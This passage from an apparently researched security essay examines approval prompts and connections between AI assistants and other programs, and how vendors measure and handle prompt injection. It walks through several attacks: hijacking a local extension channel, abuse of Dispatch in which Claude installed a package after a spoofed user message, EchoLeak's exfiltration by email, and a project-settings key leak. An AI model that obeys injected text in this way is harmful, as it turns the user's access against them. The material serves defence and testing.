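This safeguard would also require users to give more precise instructions. If a calendar service applied it to meetings, "move it to the time in Priya's email" would fail, because the time comes from the email rather than the user. The user would have to write "Thursday at two". That is easy for one meeting but tedious for 20, so the safeguard suits rare and lasting decisions, such as giving an app access to an account, better than everyday changes.

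### A last check or a way to shift responsibility

One argument for approvals is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who uses a specialist travel company, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. No general policy can suit both people. An approval can also stop a harmful action after every other safeguard has failed, which is why Anthropic still recommends that users personally review work involving money or important files.

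Critics answer that an approval protects the company more than the user if the user can't judge the request. Google tells users of auto browse, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. It promotes the feature as a way to hand over tedious work, but describes monitoring as the most important protection. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that many approvals are not meaningful reviews, citing Claude Code users' 93% approval rate.

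Michael and Roesner found that approval settings can also give users a false impression of control. They examined 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the ordinary Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for an email tool, but Claude created a draft without asking. They found no way to prevent this without blocking the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action, while its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. The companies have changed their products since then, and OpenAI now describes site permissions for its cloud browser. Still, the tests show that a setting's name is weak evidence of what it does.

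None of the 21 proposals fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents did better on that point, but Michael and Roesner could not find a way within Claude Cowork to withdraw its access to a folder from an old session.

The evidence supports the critics on routine prompts. A company that knows its users approve 97% of requests can't reasonably treat each click as an informed decision, and it should not use those clicks to excuse a failure its software could have prevented. But the evidence doesn't justify removing every prompt. The automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and it has trouble determining what the user meant, which the user is best able to clarify.

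Developers can therefore reserve approval prompts for hard-to-undo actions that the user can understand. Fixed rules and automatic checks can handle the rest, and should keep running after the user approves an action. In the rescheduling example, the assistant could read the email and the calendar without asking, then show one screen with the old time, the new time, the guests and the reply to Priya. One button would approve exactly those changes. If a page contained instructions to connect an outside app, the assistant could refuse and leave the user to open the consent screen in an ordinary tab.

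## Connecting the assistant to desktop programs and office data

The approvals described so far involve one assistant in one host, but many assistants now also pass work to other programs. A user can type a request on a phone and have an agent on their office computer carry it out, or ask a programming agent to test a website in the browser. The program that receives the command often has privileges that the sender lacks. For example, a desktop agent can open files on a computer that a web page can't. An attacker who controls the page and can send commands to the agent therefore gains access to those files without breaking any of the browser's rules.

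This is the confused deputy problem involving two programs. The receiving program has to check whether a command came from the user, but it can usually identify only the program or account that delivered it.

### How the programs connect

Some connections stay on one computer. Chrome and related browsers let an extension start a desktop program and exchange messages with it, a feature called native messaging. A small file on the computer names the program and the extensions that may start it. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* points out that such a program runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's own permissions. The writer had installed Claude's Mac app but none of Anthropic's extensions, and found that the Brave browser was already set up to let three extension IDs start Claude's helper program. "Spyware" is too strong, since the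 file does nothing until one of those extensions is installed. But someone who installs a desktop app has little reason to expect it to also let browser extensions start a program outside the sandbox.

Other connections run through the vendor's servers. The user logs in to the same account on several devices, and the servers pass requests between them. The user can then send a task from a phone to a computer in another building.

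Connectors reach services such as Gmail or Slack through an interface meant for programs rather than through their websites. Anthropic says Claude typically uses the fastest method, and lists the browser and screen control as the alternatives when there is no connector. Developers can restrict a connector more easily than screen control, because each call names one operation. But a badly written connector can still do great harm. Koi found that Anthropic's Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes connectors for Claude Desktop did not filter text before using it in commands to the computer, so a hostile website could run code on the user's machine when they asked Claude an ordinary question.

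| Connection | Who can send text or commands | What the receiver can do that the sender can't | What the receiver can usually verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| channel on one computer, from a desktop program to the browser | programs on that computer | act on websites where the user is logged in | which user's account the program runs under |
| cloud account shared by several devices | any device or browser logged in to the account | open files and run programs on the computer | which account sent the command |
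| connector to mail or files | anyone who can email the user or share a file | search the user's private data | at most, who sent the message or file |

### The local channel to Claude's extension

Anthropic built a channel that lets Claude Code use the browser through the Claude in Chrome extension. Matt Hand of Origin, a company that monitors AI agents on computers, came across it on a Windows machine. *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026) explains that a helper program receives requests from other programs and passes them to the extension, which carries them out in the browser.

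The helper did not require a connecting program to identify itself. Any program running under the user's account could send it requests, as could an administrator or the system itself. The channel refused connections from other computers but accepted up to five programs at once, so a hostile program could run alongside Claude Code without interrupting it. The Mac version also let any program running as the user connect.

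As a second safeguard, the extension asked the user before it acted on a new website. Hand saw this prompt when he tried to run JavaScript on an ordinary website. But the extension saved the user's answers in an ordinary, unsigned file and trusted whatever the file contained. Hand added an unapproved website to the file, and the extension then ran JavaScript there without asking. A single approval covered every tool on a site, so permission to read a page also allowed the extension to run code on it. In the full demonstration, Hand's program took a website's cookies from a tab the user already had open, and no new window appeared. The same storage held unencrypted keys to the user's Anthropic account.

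Anthropic closed the report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Chromium's developers take the same view of local attacks. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic's channel makes the attack easier because it provides a ready-made tool for using logged-in websites, and the attacker's activity looks like Claude's normal work. Blocking content scripts from the extension's storage would not have helped, because another program on the computer can edit the file directly.

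Hand suggests that programs present a token for each session before the helper accepts their requests, and that the extension sign each saved permission so that it can detect changes to them. The token would not be simple to add, because Claude also runs inside other programs, such as code editors, and each would need a way to get it. Signing helps only if a hostile program can't obtain the signing key, which is hard to guarantee when that program has the same rights as the user. Hand also suggests having Anthropic's server confirm each permission, which would be harder to get around but would make the extension depend on the server for every new site. Storing the account keys in the operating system's password store has few drawbacks, and Anthropic could have done it regardless of what it thought of the rest of the report.

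### ThisBash and the end of Dispatch

Dispatch is an Anthropic feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can open files and run commands on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, the desktop agent could use the user's local files, connectors and apps while the computer was awake and Claude Desktop was open. Anthropic warned on the same page that a manipulated instruction could lead to irreversible actions. It advised people to connect the devices only if they were comfortable with "what they could do, not just what you intend them to do".

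The warning described commands sent from the phone. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted them from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore give Claude Desktop tasks in the user's name. BragJack had used similar access to control assistants inside the browser, but these commands reached the operating system.

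In the test, the script prompted Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. Claude hesitated, then went ahead after a reassuring message that seemed to come from the user. Claude asked for approval, but the requests appeared on claude.ai, where the script could approve them. The package only opened the Calculator app. A real attacker could have used the same step to steal files or install a back door, as far as Claude's permissions on the computer allowed.

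The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the browser and Claude Desktop were on the same computer in this test. Because Dispatch connects devices through the user's account, the researchers say the extension could also have reached a different computer, but they did not demonstrate this. They worry most about an employee who logs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop. An extension in that person's browser at home could then run programs on the laptop, where the employer's source code and passwords are stored. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces. The company sells security for such computers and gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

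Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14, 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later, but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On October 13, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The flaw still worked when Weizman published the findings on November 4, and Anthropic was telling existing users on its help page that they could keep using the feature "for now".

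Anthropic missed its October target. On November 30, it emailed users that it would shut Dispatch down in stages from December 7, according to *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Dispatch was therefore still running in early December, more than six months after Anthropic learned of the flaw. *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that each account gets seven days' notice and that, after the account's shutdown date, the user can no longer send Dispatch messages or pair a new phone. People who don't need the feature can turn it off sooner.

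Retiring Dispatch removes one route to the desktop, but Anthropic offers others. Januschewsky names three successors: a new version of Claude's Projects for work with files on the computer, Remote Control for programming, and Cowork in the cloud for most other tasks. Weizman says that extensions can carry out the same attack through Remote Control and Cowork sessions. The published research tests neither, so Weizman's claim is a reason to examine them but doesn't prove a flaw.

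Remote Control lets a user continue a Claude Code session from the Claude app or any browser, while the code still runs on the user's computer. Anthropic says the connection uses several short-lived credentials, each limited to one purpose, which reduces the damage if someone steals one. A malicious browser extension may not need to steal a credential, because it can use the web page while the user is logged in. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* says the feature stays off on Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator turns it on, which gives companies some protection.

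### Why being logged in is not enough

A session cookie shows that someone logged in correctly, perhaps weeks ago, but not that a person is at the keyboard now or that this person wrote, or even saw, the latest command. An extension's script on the page uses the same cookie, so its requests look the same to the server as the user's own.

Websites have dealt with this gap for years because of cross-site request forgery, and many now ask for further evidence before an important action. For example, a bank may let a logged-in customer view their balance but ask them to confirm a payment in a separate phone app that shows the recipient and the amount. The confirmation shows that the customer wants this particular payment, which a login alone can't show because it only identifies the customer.

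How much evidence a service needs before acting on a command depends on what the command can do. When claude.ai offered only conversation, someone who misused a session could read private chats, a serious but limited harm. Once the same session could direct an agent on a computer, misusing it could mean running programs there, even though the user still only had to log in to a website.

The user authorised a channel by turning on Dispatch and giving it access to folders, but did not approve every command that might later arrive through it. On a work laptop, the employee may not have had the right to open the channel, because the computer and the files belong to the employer.

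### EchoLeak and incoming mail

With a connector, an outsider can reach the assistant without the user's session, because the assistant's normal work includes reading mail and shared files that can contain strangers' text. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let an attacker target an employee's data by sending one email, without the employee clicking anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot can draw on an employee's emails, Teams chats, OneDrive files and SharePoint documents. If Copilot read the attacker's email while answering a question, the text in it could make Copilot find private data and put it in a web address that led to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) compared EchoLeak to attacks on a dozen earlier products.

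The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected text and a rule that removed links from answers.

Copilot's ordinary access controls did not help because Copilot was using the access of an employee who was allowed to see the data. The mistake was letting an outsider's email influence a search that ran with the employee's rights. The researchers who found the flaw called this kind of mistake an "LLM scope violation", according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). A traditional mail program avoids this problem because it displays a stranger's message but never acts on its wording.

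Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

EchoLeak no longer works, so it is now useful mainly as a design lesson. The broader defences Microsoft listed in July 2025 made such attacks harder but did not remove the underlying weakness, since SearchLeak took data from the same product a year later. Willison blames the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet involved the same combination.

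Some vendors now let companies restrict what a connector reads. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a setting that stops Claude from reading Microsoft 365 content with labels the company blocks. Anthropic promises this only "on a best-effort basis". The setting also depends on employees labelling their documents, so an unlabelled email that contains a password would remain readable. It is still useful for a legal or personnel department that already labels its files, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

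### Workspace trust in code editors

Programmers face a similar problem when they open other people's projects. A project's folder may contain settings that make the code editor run programs, for instance to build or test the software. Someone who opens the folder only to read it could run a stranger's code. A setting called workspace trust decides whether a project's files may run code. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files. If the user says no, the editor opens the folder in a restricted mode that turns off automatic tasks and some extensions.

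An AI assistant gives project files more influence, because they can contain standing instructions for the model, a list of tools to connect, and settings for the assistant itself. Claude Code, which runs in a terminal or inside an editor, shows its own trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a new folder. Anthropic says tool servers listed in the project need separate approval. Separating the two is sensible because a programmer may want help reading a project without starting the programs that came with it.

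A flaw in Claude Code, known as CVE-2026-21852, showed why the timing of a trust prompt matters. Claude Code read a project's settings before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. One setting could change where Claude Code sent its requests, so a hostile project could direct them to an attacker's server, along with the key to the user's Anthropic account. By the time the user refused to trust the folder, the attacker might already have the key. The security company Penligent, drawing on research by Check Point, writes that the attack began when a developer copied and opened an untrusted project. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65 of Claude Code, and current versions are much newer.

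The red warning banner in Claude's side panel also came too late. A program should ask whether the user trusts the folder before it acts on anything inside, including settings that don't look like code. This may delay the assistant's start by a second or two, which is a minor drawback.

Workspace trust has limits even when it works as intended. A programmer usually has to trust a project to build and test it, so declining is often impractical. That trust also tends to persist, even though someone else may later add harmful files to the project. Because Claude Code's dialog appears in interactive sessions, a company that starts the agent from a script has to decide beforehand which folders it may use. For unfamiliar projects, a separate virtual machine without the programmer's passwords offers better protection, but it takes longer to set up than accepting the dialog.

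### Checking commands from other devices

Pairing is the usual way to control which devices can command an assistant. The user links two devices once, and the receiving device then accepts commands only from linked devices. Dispatch had a pairing step for phones, but it also accepted an unpaired web session. Anthropic could have refused such sessions with little effect on users, since the website showed no link to Dispatch when Weizman tested it.

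Pairing helps less when the browser is meant to be the remote control, as it can be with Claude Code, because a malicious extension in the paired browser would benefit from the user's trust. Anthropic lets organisations require Trusted Devices for Remote Control. This could stop an unknown home computer from commanding a work laptop, but not an extension on a computer the company has approved. Users also need an easy way to remove a device. On its help page for Dispatch, Anthropic told users to know how to revoke access quickly, but The Hacker News notes that the page did not explain how.

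Confirmation on the receiving machine is better evidence of the user's approval, because a browser extension can't click a button in a desktop app's own window. With this check, the package in Weizman's test would not have been installed unless someone at the computer approved it. The drawback is that people use remote commands when they are away from the computer. A paired phone could show the request instead, and Dispatch already sent phone notifications when Claude needed the user's permission. This works only if the web page doesn't also offer an "Allow" button. The request should name the computer and the exact action, so that a person with two machines knows which one will change.

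The studies of approval fatigue suggest that people would soon stop reading remote confirmation requests if they had to approve every step. Developers could reserve confirmation for commands that install software, run a new program or open a new folder. It would also protect less against the attack Hand described, since a hostile program on the same computer with permission to control the screen may be able to click the button itself.

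Giving remote commands fewer rights than local ones is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention. For example, Anthropic's Cowork sessions in the cloud can use connected folders on a computer only while the desktop app is open, and only if the user started the session on the desktop or it is a scheduled task. A session started by a hijacked web page would not qualify, provided the server correctly records where the session began. But users also want to do more from their phones, and vendors are adding features that let them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 20 describe a feature that lets Claude see the computer's screen and work in desktop apps. Users can direct it from the web or a phone where "Computer access" is on. The folder limit gives less protection if the same remote user can open those folders on the screen.

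For the mail and calendar panel, a phone could be allowed to ask about meetings and prepare replies, while only someone at the computer could add a connector or change the approval mode. Most people would rarely notice the difference. Programmers would notice it more because they routinely install packages, and they might need a list of approved packages that they could install remotely. If developers can add only one of these protections, narrower rights are probably the best choice, since they limit the damage even when an attacker has a paired device or the user approves something without reading it. Of these protections, only narrower rights would have helped against EchoLeak, where the hostile text arrived by email and no unauthorised device was involved.

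Employers can reduce the risk without waiting for vendors by keeping personal and work accounts apart. If a work laptop is logged in only to the company's Claude account, an extension on a home computer logged in to a personal account can't reach the laptop. Separation doesn't protect against a malicious extension on the laptop itself, and employees lose access at work to the conversations and preferences saved in their personal accounts. Employers also have to enforce it, since Forever Security found personal accounts on work computers. Duggan (2026), in *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch*, recommends separate accounts and suggests an alert whenever Claude Desktop installs software that nobody requested. Such alerts could be frequent on a programmer's computer, but they should be rare enough on an accountant's for someone to check each one.

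## Testing the boundaries and judging vulnerability reports

Companies change these products every few weeks, so anyone who relies on an approval screen or a limit on remote commands needs to test the version in use. A prompt injection does harm only if the model follows the attacker's text and the host then allows the resulting action. If a planted instruction has no effect, a tester who looks only at the outcome can't tell whether the host blocked the action or the model happened to ignore the text.

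### Testing the model and the host separately

To test the model, a tester plants instructions in web pages, emails or documents, gives the assistant ordinary tasks involving that content, and measures the percentage of runs in which it follows the planted instructions. This percentage is called the attack success rate. The test needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same text each time.

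To test the host, assume that the model has already obeyed a malicious instruction. In a developer's test copy, a short program can replace the model and request a forbidden action. For the mail and calendar panel, the program could try to send a message to an unknown address. The panel should show the recipient and the full text, and send nothing until someone clicks the button. Ordinary code normally gives the same result every time, so one test of each tool in each approval mode may be enough. A safeguard that is itself a model, such as Chrome's User Alignment Critic, needs repeated tests too.

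Outside researchers usually can't replace the model, so they infer the host's limits from the assistant's behaviour. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early experiments, ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from embedded frames in its summaries, but it no longer did by the time of their official tests. They suspect that this restriction came from the model rather than the browser. If so, it could disappear with the next model, unlike Firefox's restriction, which is built into the browser.

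### Anthropic's injection rates

Anthropic released a preview of its Chrome extension in August 2025. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when Claude worked autonomously, and 11.2% after Anthropic added safeguards. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". At the time, Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous use, and the extension asked before high-risk actions by default. By default, the newer side panel works without asking about each step, so rates for autonomous use matter more to ordinary users than they did in 2025.

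In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the newest safeguards, about 1% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes this as still a "meaningful risk".

By August 2026 Anthropic had retired its original test because none of the attacks succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed against these attacks 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading method, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the difference from the earlier 1%.

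The newer models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result applied to the model with its automatic checks turned on. A system card, the report a company publishes on its tests of a new model, gives a fuller picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes 110 browser environments with ten attempts in each:

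| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

The automatic checks review each action and run probes that scan what the assistant reads for likely injections. Anthropic tested the models in Claude Cowork, which always runs the probes, so the results without safeguards describe the model alone, not a product people can use. The table also has no rate for "Skip all approvals", the mode in which nothing reviews the actions.

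Even the zeros need careful reading, because Anthropic developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the newer models. Nobody had tailored them to the automatic checks. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its coding tests used an attacker that learned from earlier attempts. A real attacker who studied the automatic checks might do better than the browser test suggests, though Anthropic says all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

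Most of the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 worked against an older Claude model, which takes over when a separate safety filter detects a request about cybersecurity or biology. This switch happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, so attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after a switch and 0.9% of the time otherwise. A reviewer who tests only the model named in the settings could therefore miss the weakest part of the product.

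Later releases need their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), its resistance got worse for text that users paste in themselves. This matters in a side panel, where someone may paste a stranger's email and ask for a reply. A test that plants instructions only in web pages would miss this decline. The September figures are no longer the newest, because the system card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has its own section on prompt injection.

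### Other companies' figures

Anthropic's main competitors have published little that a user could compare with these rates. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents after the May 2026 release of Opus 4.8. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks delivered through connectors. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta, which releases models for others to build on, tested with a public set of 97 agent tasks.

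Perplexity's 91% figure for BrowseSafe is a detection rate. The 9% of attacks that BrowseSafe misses don't necessarily succeed against Comet, because the model might ignore the injected text or the browser might block the action.

One outside benchmark, built by the security company Gray Swan from attacks submitted to public competitions, covers several companies' models. According to Anthropic, an attacker making 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

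These results suggest that Claude models resist this kind of attack unusually well, but they can't show whether Claude in Chrome is safer than Gemini in Chrome. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of graphical programs, but doesn't test the limits the browsers themselves impose. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection-specific protections, but tested the other companies' models through public services that may have had similar protections.

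### Why the rates cannot be ranked

An attack success rate depends on the attacks and test conditions as well as the model. Changing the attacks can even reverse which of two models appears safer. In Anthropic's coding tests without injection probes, Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

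The type of task matters too. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a graphical interface. A browser assistant that works from screenshots may be closer to the second case.

A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The rate rose to 4.8% in September because Gray Swan had updated the benchmark and Anthropic's results now included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted directly, since attacks written for one model tend to work best on that model.

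Companies also calculate failure rates differently. In the same browser test, Fable 5.1 failed in 2.64% of attempts but in 9.1% of environments. For its August results, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model saw, because an assistant sometimes finishes a task without opening the hostile page. For September, it chose environments in which the model always saw the attack. Opus 5's failure rate without safeguards was 3.8% in August and 2.09% in September, but this doesn't show that the model improved.

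A fair comparison would test each product with the same attacks, tasks and number of attempts, using the settings its users have. SOPBench comes closer to this than the companies' own reports do, although it includes only a few runs of Comet and Atlas.

### What 100 attempts can do

A low rate for one attempt can become a high risk over many. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

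Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63%

If each hostile attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and about 95% over 300. Harmless pages don't count as attempts, so reading 100 of them adds no risk.

Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attempts can succeed much less often than independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for one attempt in a Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 99%. The measured rate was 63%, which matches the example above only by coincidence. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

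The browser test of Fable 5.1 helps explain the gap. Its 29 successes in 1,100 attempts all came from ten of the 110 environments, whereas successes spread at random would have affected about 26. In those ten environments, 29% of attempts worked. Some combinations of task and hostile text are much more dangerous than others, and an attack that has already failed often fails again when repeated.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the simple calculation predicts, but a company that notices repeated attempts can block the attacker, making later attempts less likely to succeed. Anthropic points out that attackers outside a test usually don't know exactly which product they face and risk detection each time they try.

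An attacker can also try once on each of many people. If 1,000 people's assistants read the same hostile email and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But assistants that run the same model with the same settings share its weaknesses, so a 1% average could mean that most hostile emails fool none of them and an occasional one fools hundreds before the company responds.

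The same reasoning applies to a result of zero. If the true success rate were 0.27%, there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,100 independent attempts would all fail. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of only 110 environments, so its zeros are weaker evidence than 1,100 independent attempts would be. They support the claim that such attacks rarely work, but they can't rule out a successful attack in a situation the test didn't include.

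### What vendors count as a vulnerability

No published rate can guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, so the host's limits matter even when nobody has a working attack. Vendors disagree about whether a weakness in those limits is enough for a valid report.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner told every vendor about their findings more than 60 days before publishing. They described "thoughtful responses" from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. The researchers considered their test on Atlas a full proof of concept, so they and OpenAI seem to have had different standards for a complete attack.

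On the team's web page, which differs from the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner list Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that had not replied, and they omit Perplexity. They may have meant Perplexity in one of those places. The paper's list is consistent and includes every vendor, so OpenAI's refusal is the only one the evidence clearly supports.

Anthropic closed one of Manifold's reports as informational because an attacker could not yet reach the weakness, and Perplexity at first saw no security impact in CometJacking. Microsoft, by contrast, published severity scores even for Copilot flaws that required no action from customers.

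Even a complete demonstration doesn't guarantee agreement. In June 2026, LayerX showed that six AI browsers and extensions could leak a user's login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Three smaller vendors, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not respond.

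### Should a report need a working attack?

A company has good reasons to ask for a full demonstration. Engineers have limited time, and a working attack shows that the problem is real and how much harm it can do. It also gives them a test to run after the fix. Without a working attack, a researcher may mistake an intended feature for a flaw. For example, an assistant that reads two websites crosses a boundary between origins, but the user may have asked it to compare them.

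The main argument against requiring a working injection from every reporter is that it makes the report depend on the model's response, which is the part of the attack that changes most. A model may resist a researcher's text and follow someone else's a month later, even though the host's rules haven't changed. The requirement also means that a person who understands browser boundaries must be good at writing injections too. It may also encourage people to develop and share working attacks that weren't needed to fix the flaw.

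OpenAI's position is particularly hard to defend because it acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If OpenAI expects some injections to succeed, it should want to know what its browser would allow when they do. Chromium's developers already reason this way about compromised renderers.

It would be better to accept a report only if it shows that the host allowed something the company's own documentation, or a long-standing browser rule, says it should prevent. Accepting every report of a crossed boundary would go too far, because useful assistants cross boundaries all the time. The researcher could simulate a successful injection by asking the assistant to take the action, as the Washington team did. The company could then consider how difficult a real attack would be when deciding how severe the flaw is and how quickly to fix it.

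This rule would still leave disputes. A vendor could avoid reports by promising very little in its documentation, and a researcher's request may not be a good substitute for an injection if the host treats text from the user differently from text on a page. Vendors would also receive more reports, but a reviewer could reject many of them quickly by checking whether any stated rule had failed, which is easier than judging whether someone might write a better injection.

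### Tests to repeat after each release

A review can go out of date within weeks. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's earlier experiments, Gemini in Chrome could not type on web pages, but it could once Google had added auto browse. A new model, browser version, extension or default setting should therefore lead to another round of tests, using test accounts and harmless data:

1. Record the versions of the host, its Chromium base, the extension, the main model and any model that may replace it. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker can combine prompt injection with an unpatched browser flaw to take over the whole browser.
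2. Test the host by assuming that the model obeys the attacker. Cover every tool in each approval mode, and every route by which a prompt can arrive, including links, other extensions and remote devices.
3. Test the model with both old and new injections, in pasted text as well as web pages. Check that the assistant actually read the planted text, and report the results by attempt and by scenario.
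4. Run ordinary tasks, including some that need two websites. An assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect injection score.
5. Repeat the test from every earlier vulnerability report, including reports that the company closed as duplicates.

A small company may not be able to run thousands of injection attempts after each update. It should prioritize the host tests, which need fewer runs and give clearer results, and use the vendor's published rates as rough evidence about the model.

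Judging a fix takes more than repeating the original attack, because a developer can stop one attack without removing its cause:

| Evidence after a fix | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The reported attack no longer works | the fix may block only that wording, button or sender |
| Variations of the attack also fail | the model may be refusing actions that the host would still allow |
| The host blocks the action even when a test program replaces the model | another tool or approval mode may allow the same action |
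| The developer has corrected the mistaken trust decision everywhere the product relied on it | people may still be using older versions |

ClaudeBleed shows why the last row is the strongest evidence. Anthropic's first fix left the extension's trust in claude.ai in place, and Manifold soon found another way to exploit that trust. A reviewer who asked which trust decision Anthropic had changed could have seen the problem before anyone found the new attack.

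Customers usually can't inspect the code, especially when the vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers. They can ask the vendor when it fixed the flaw, which versions were affected, what caused it, and whether whoever reported it has retested it, as Koi did after Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt.
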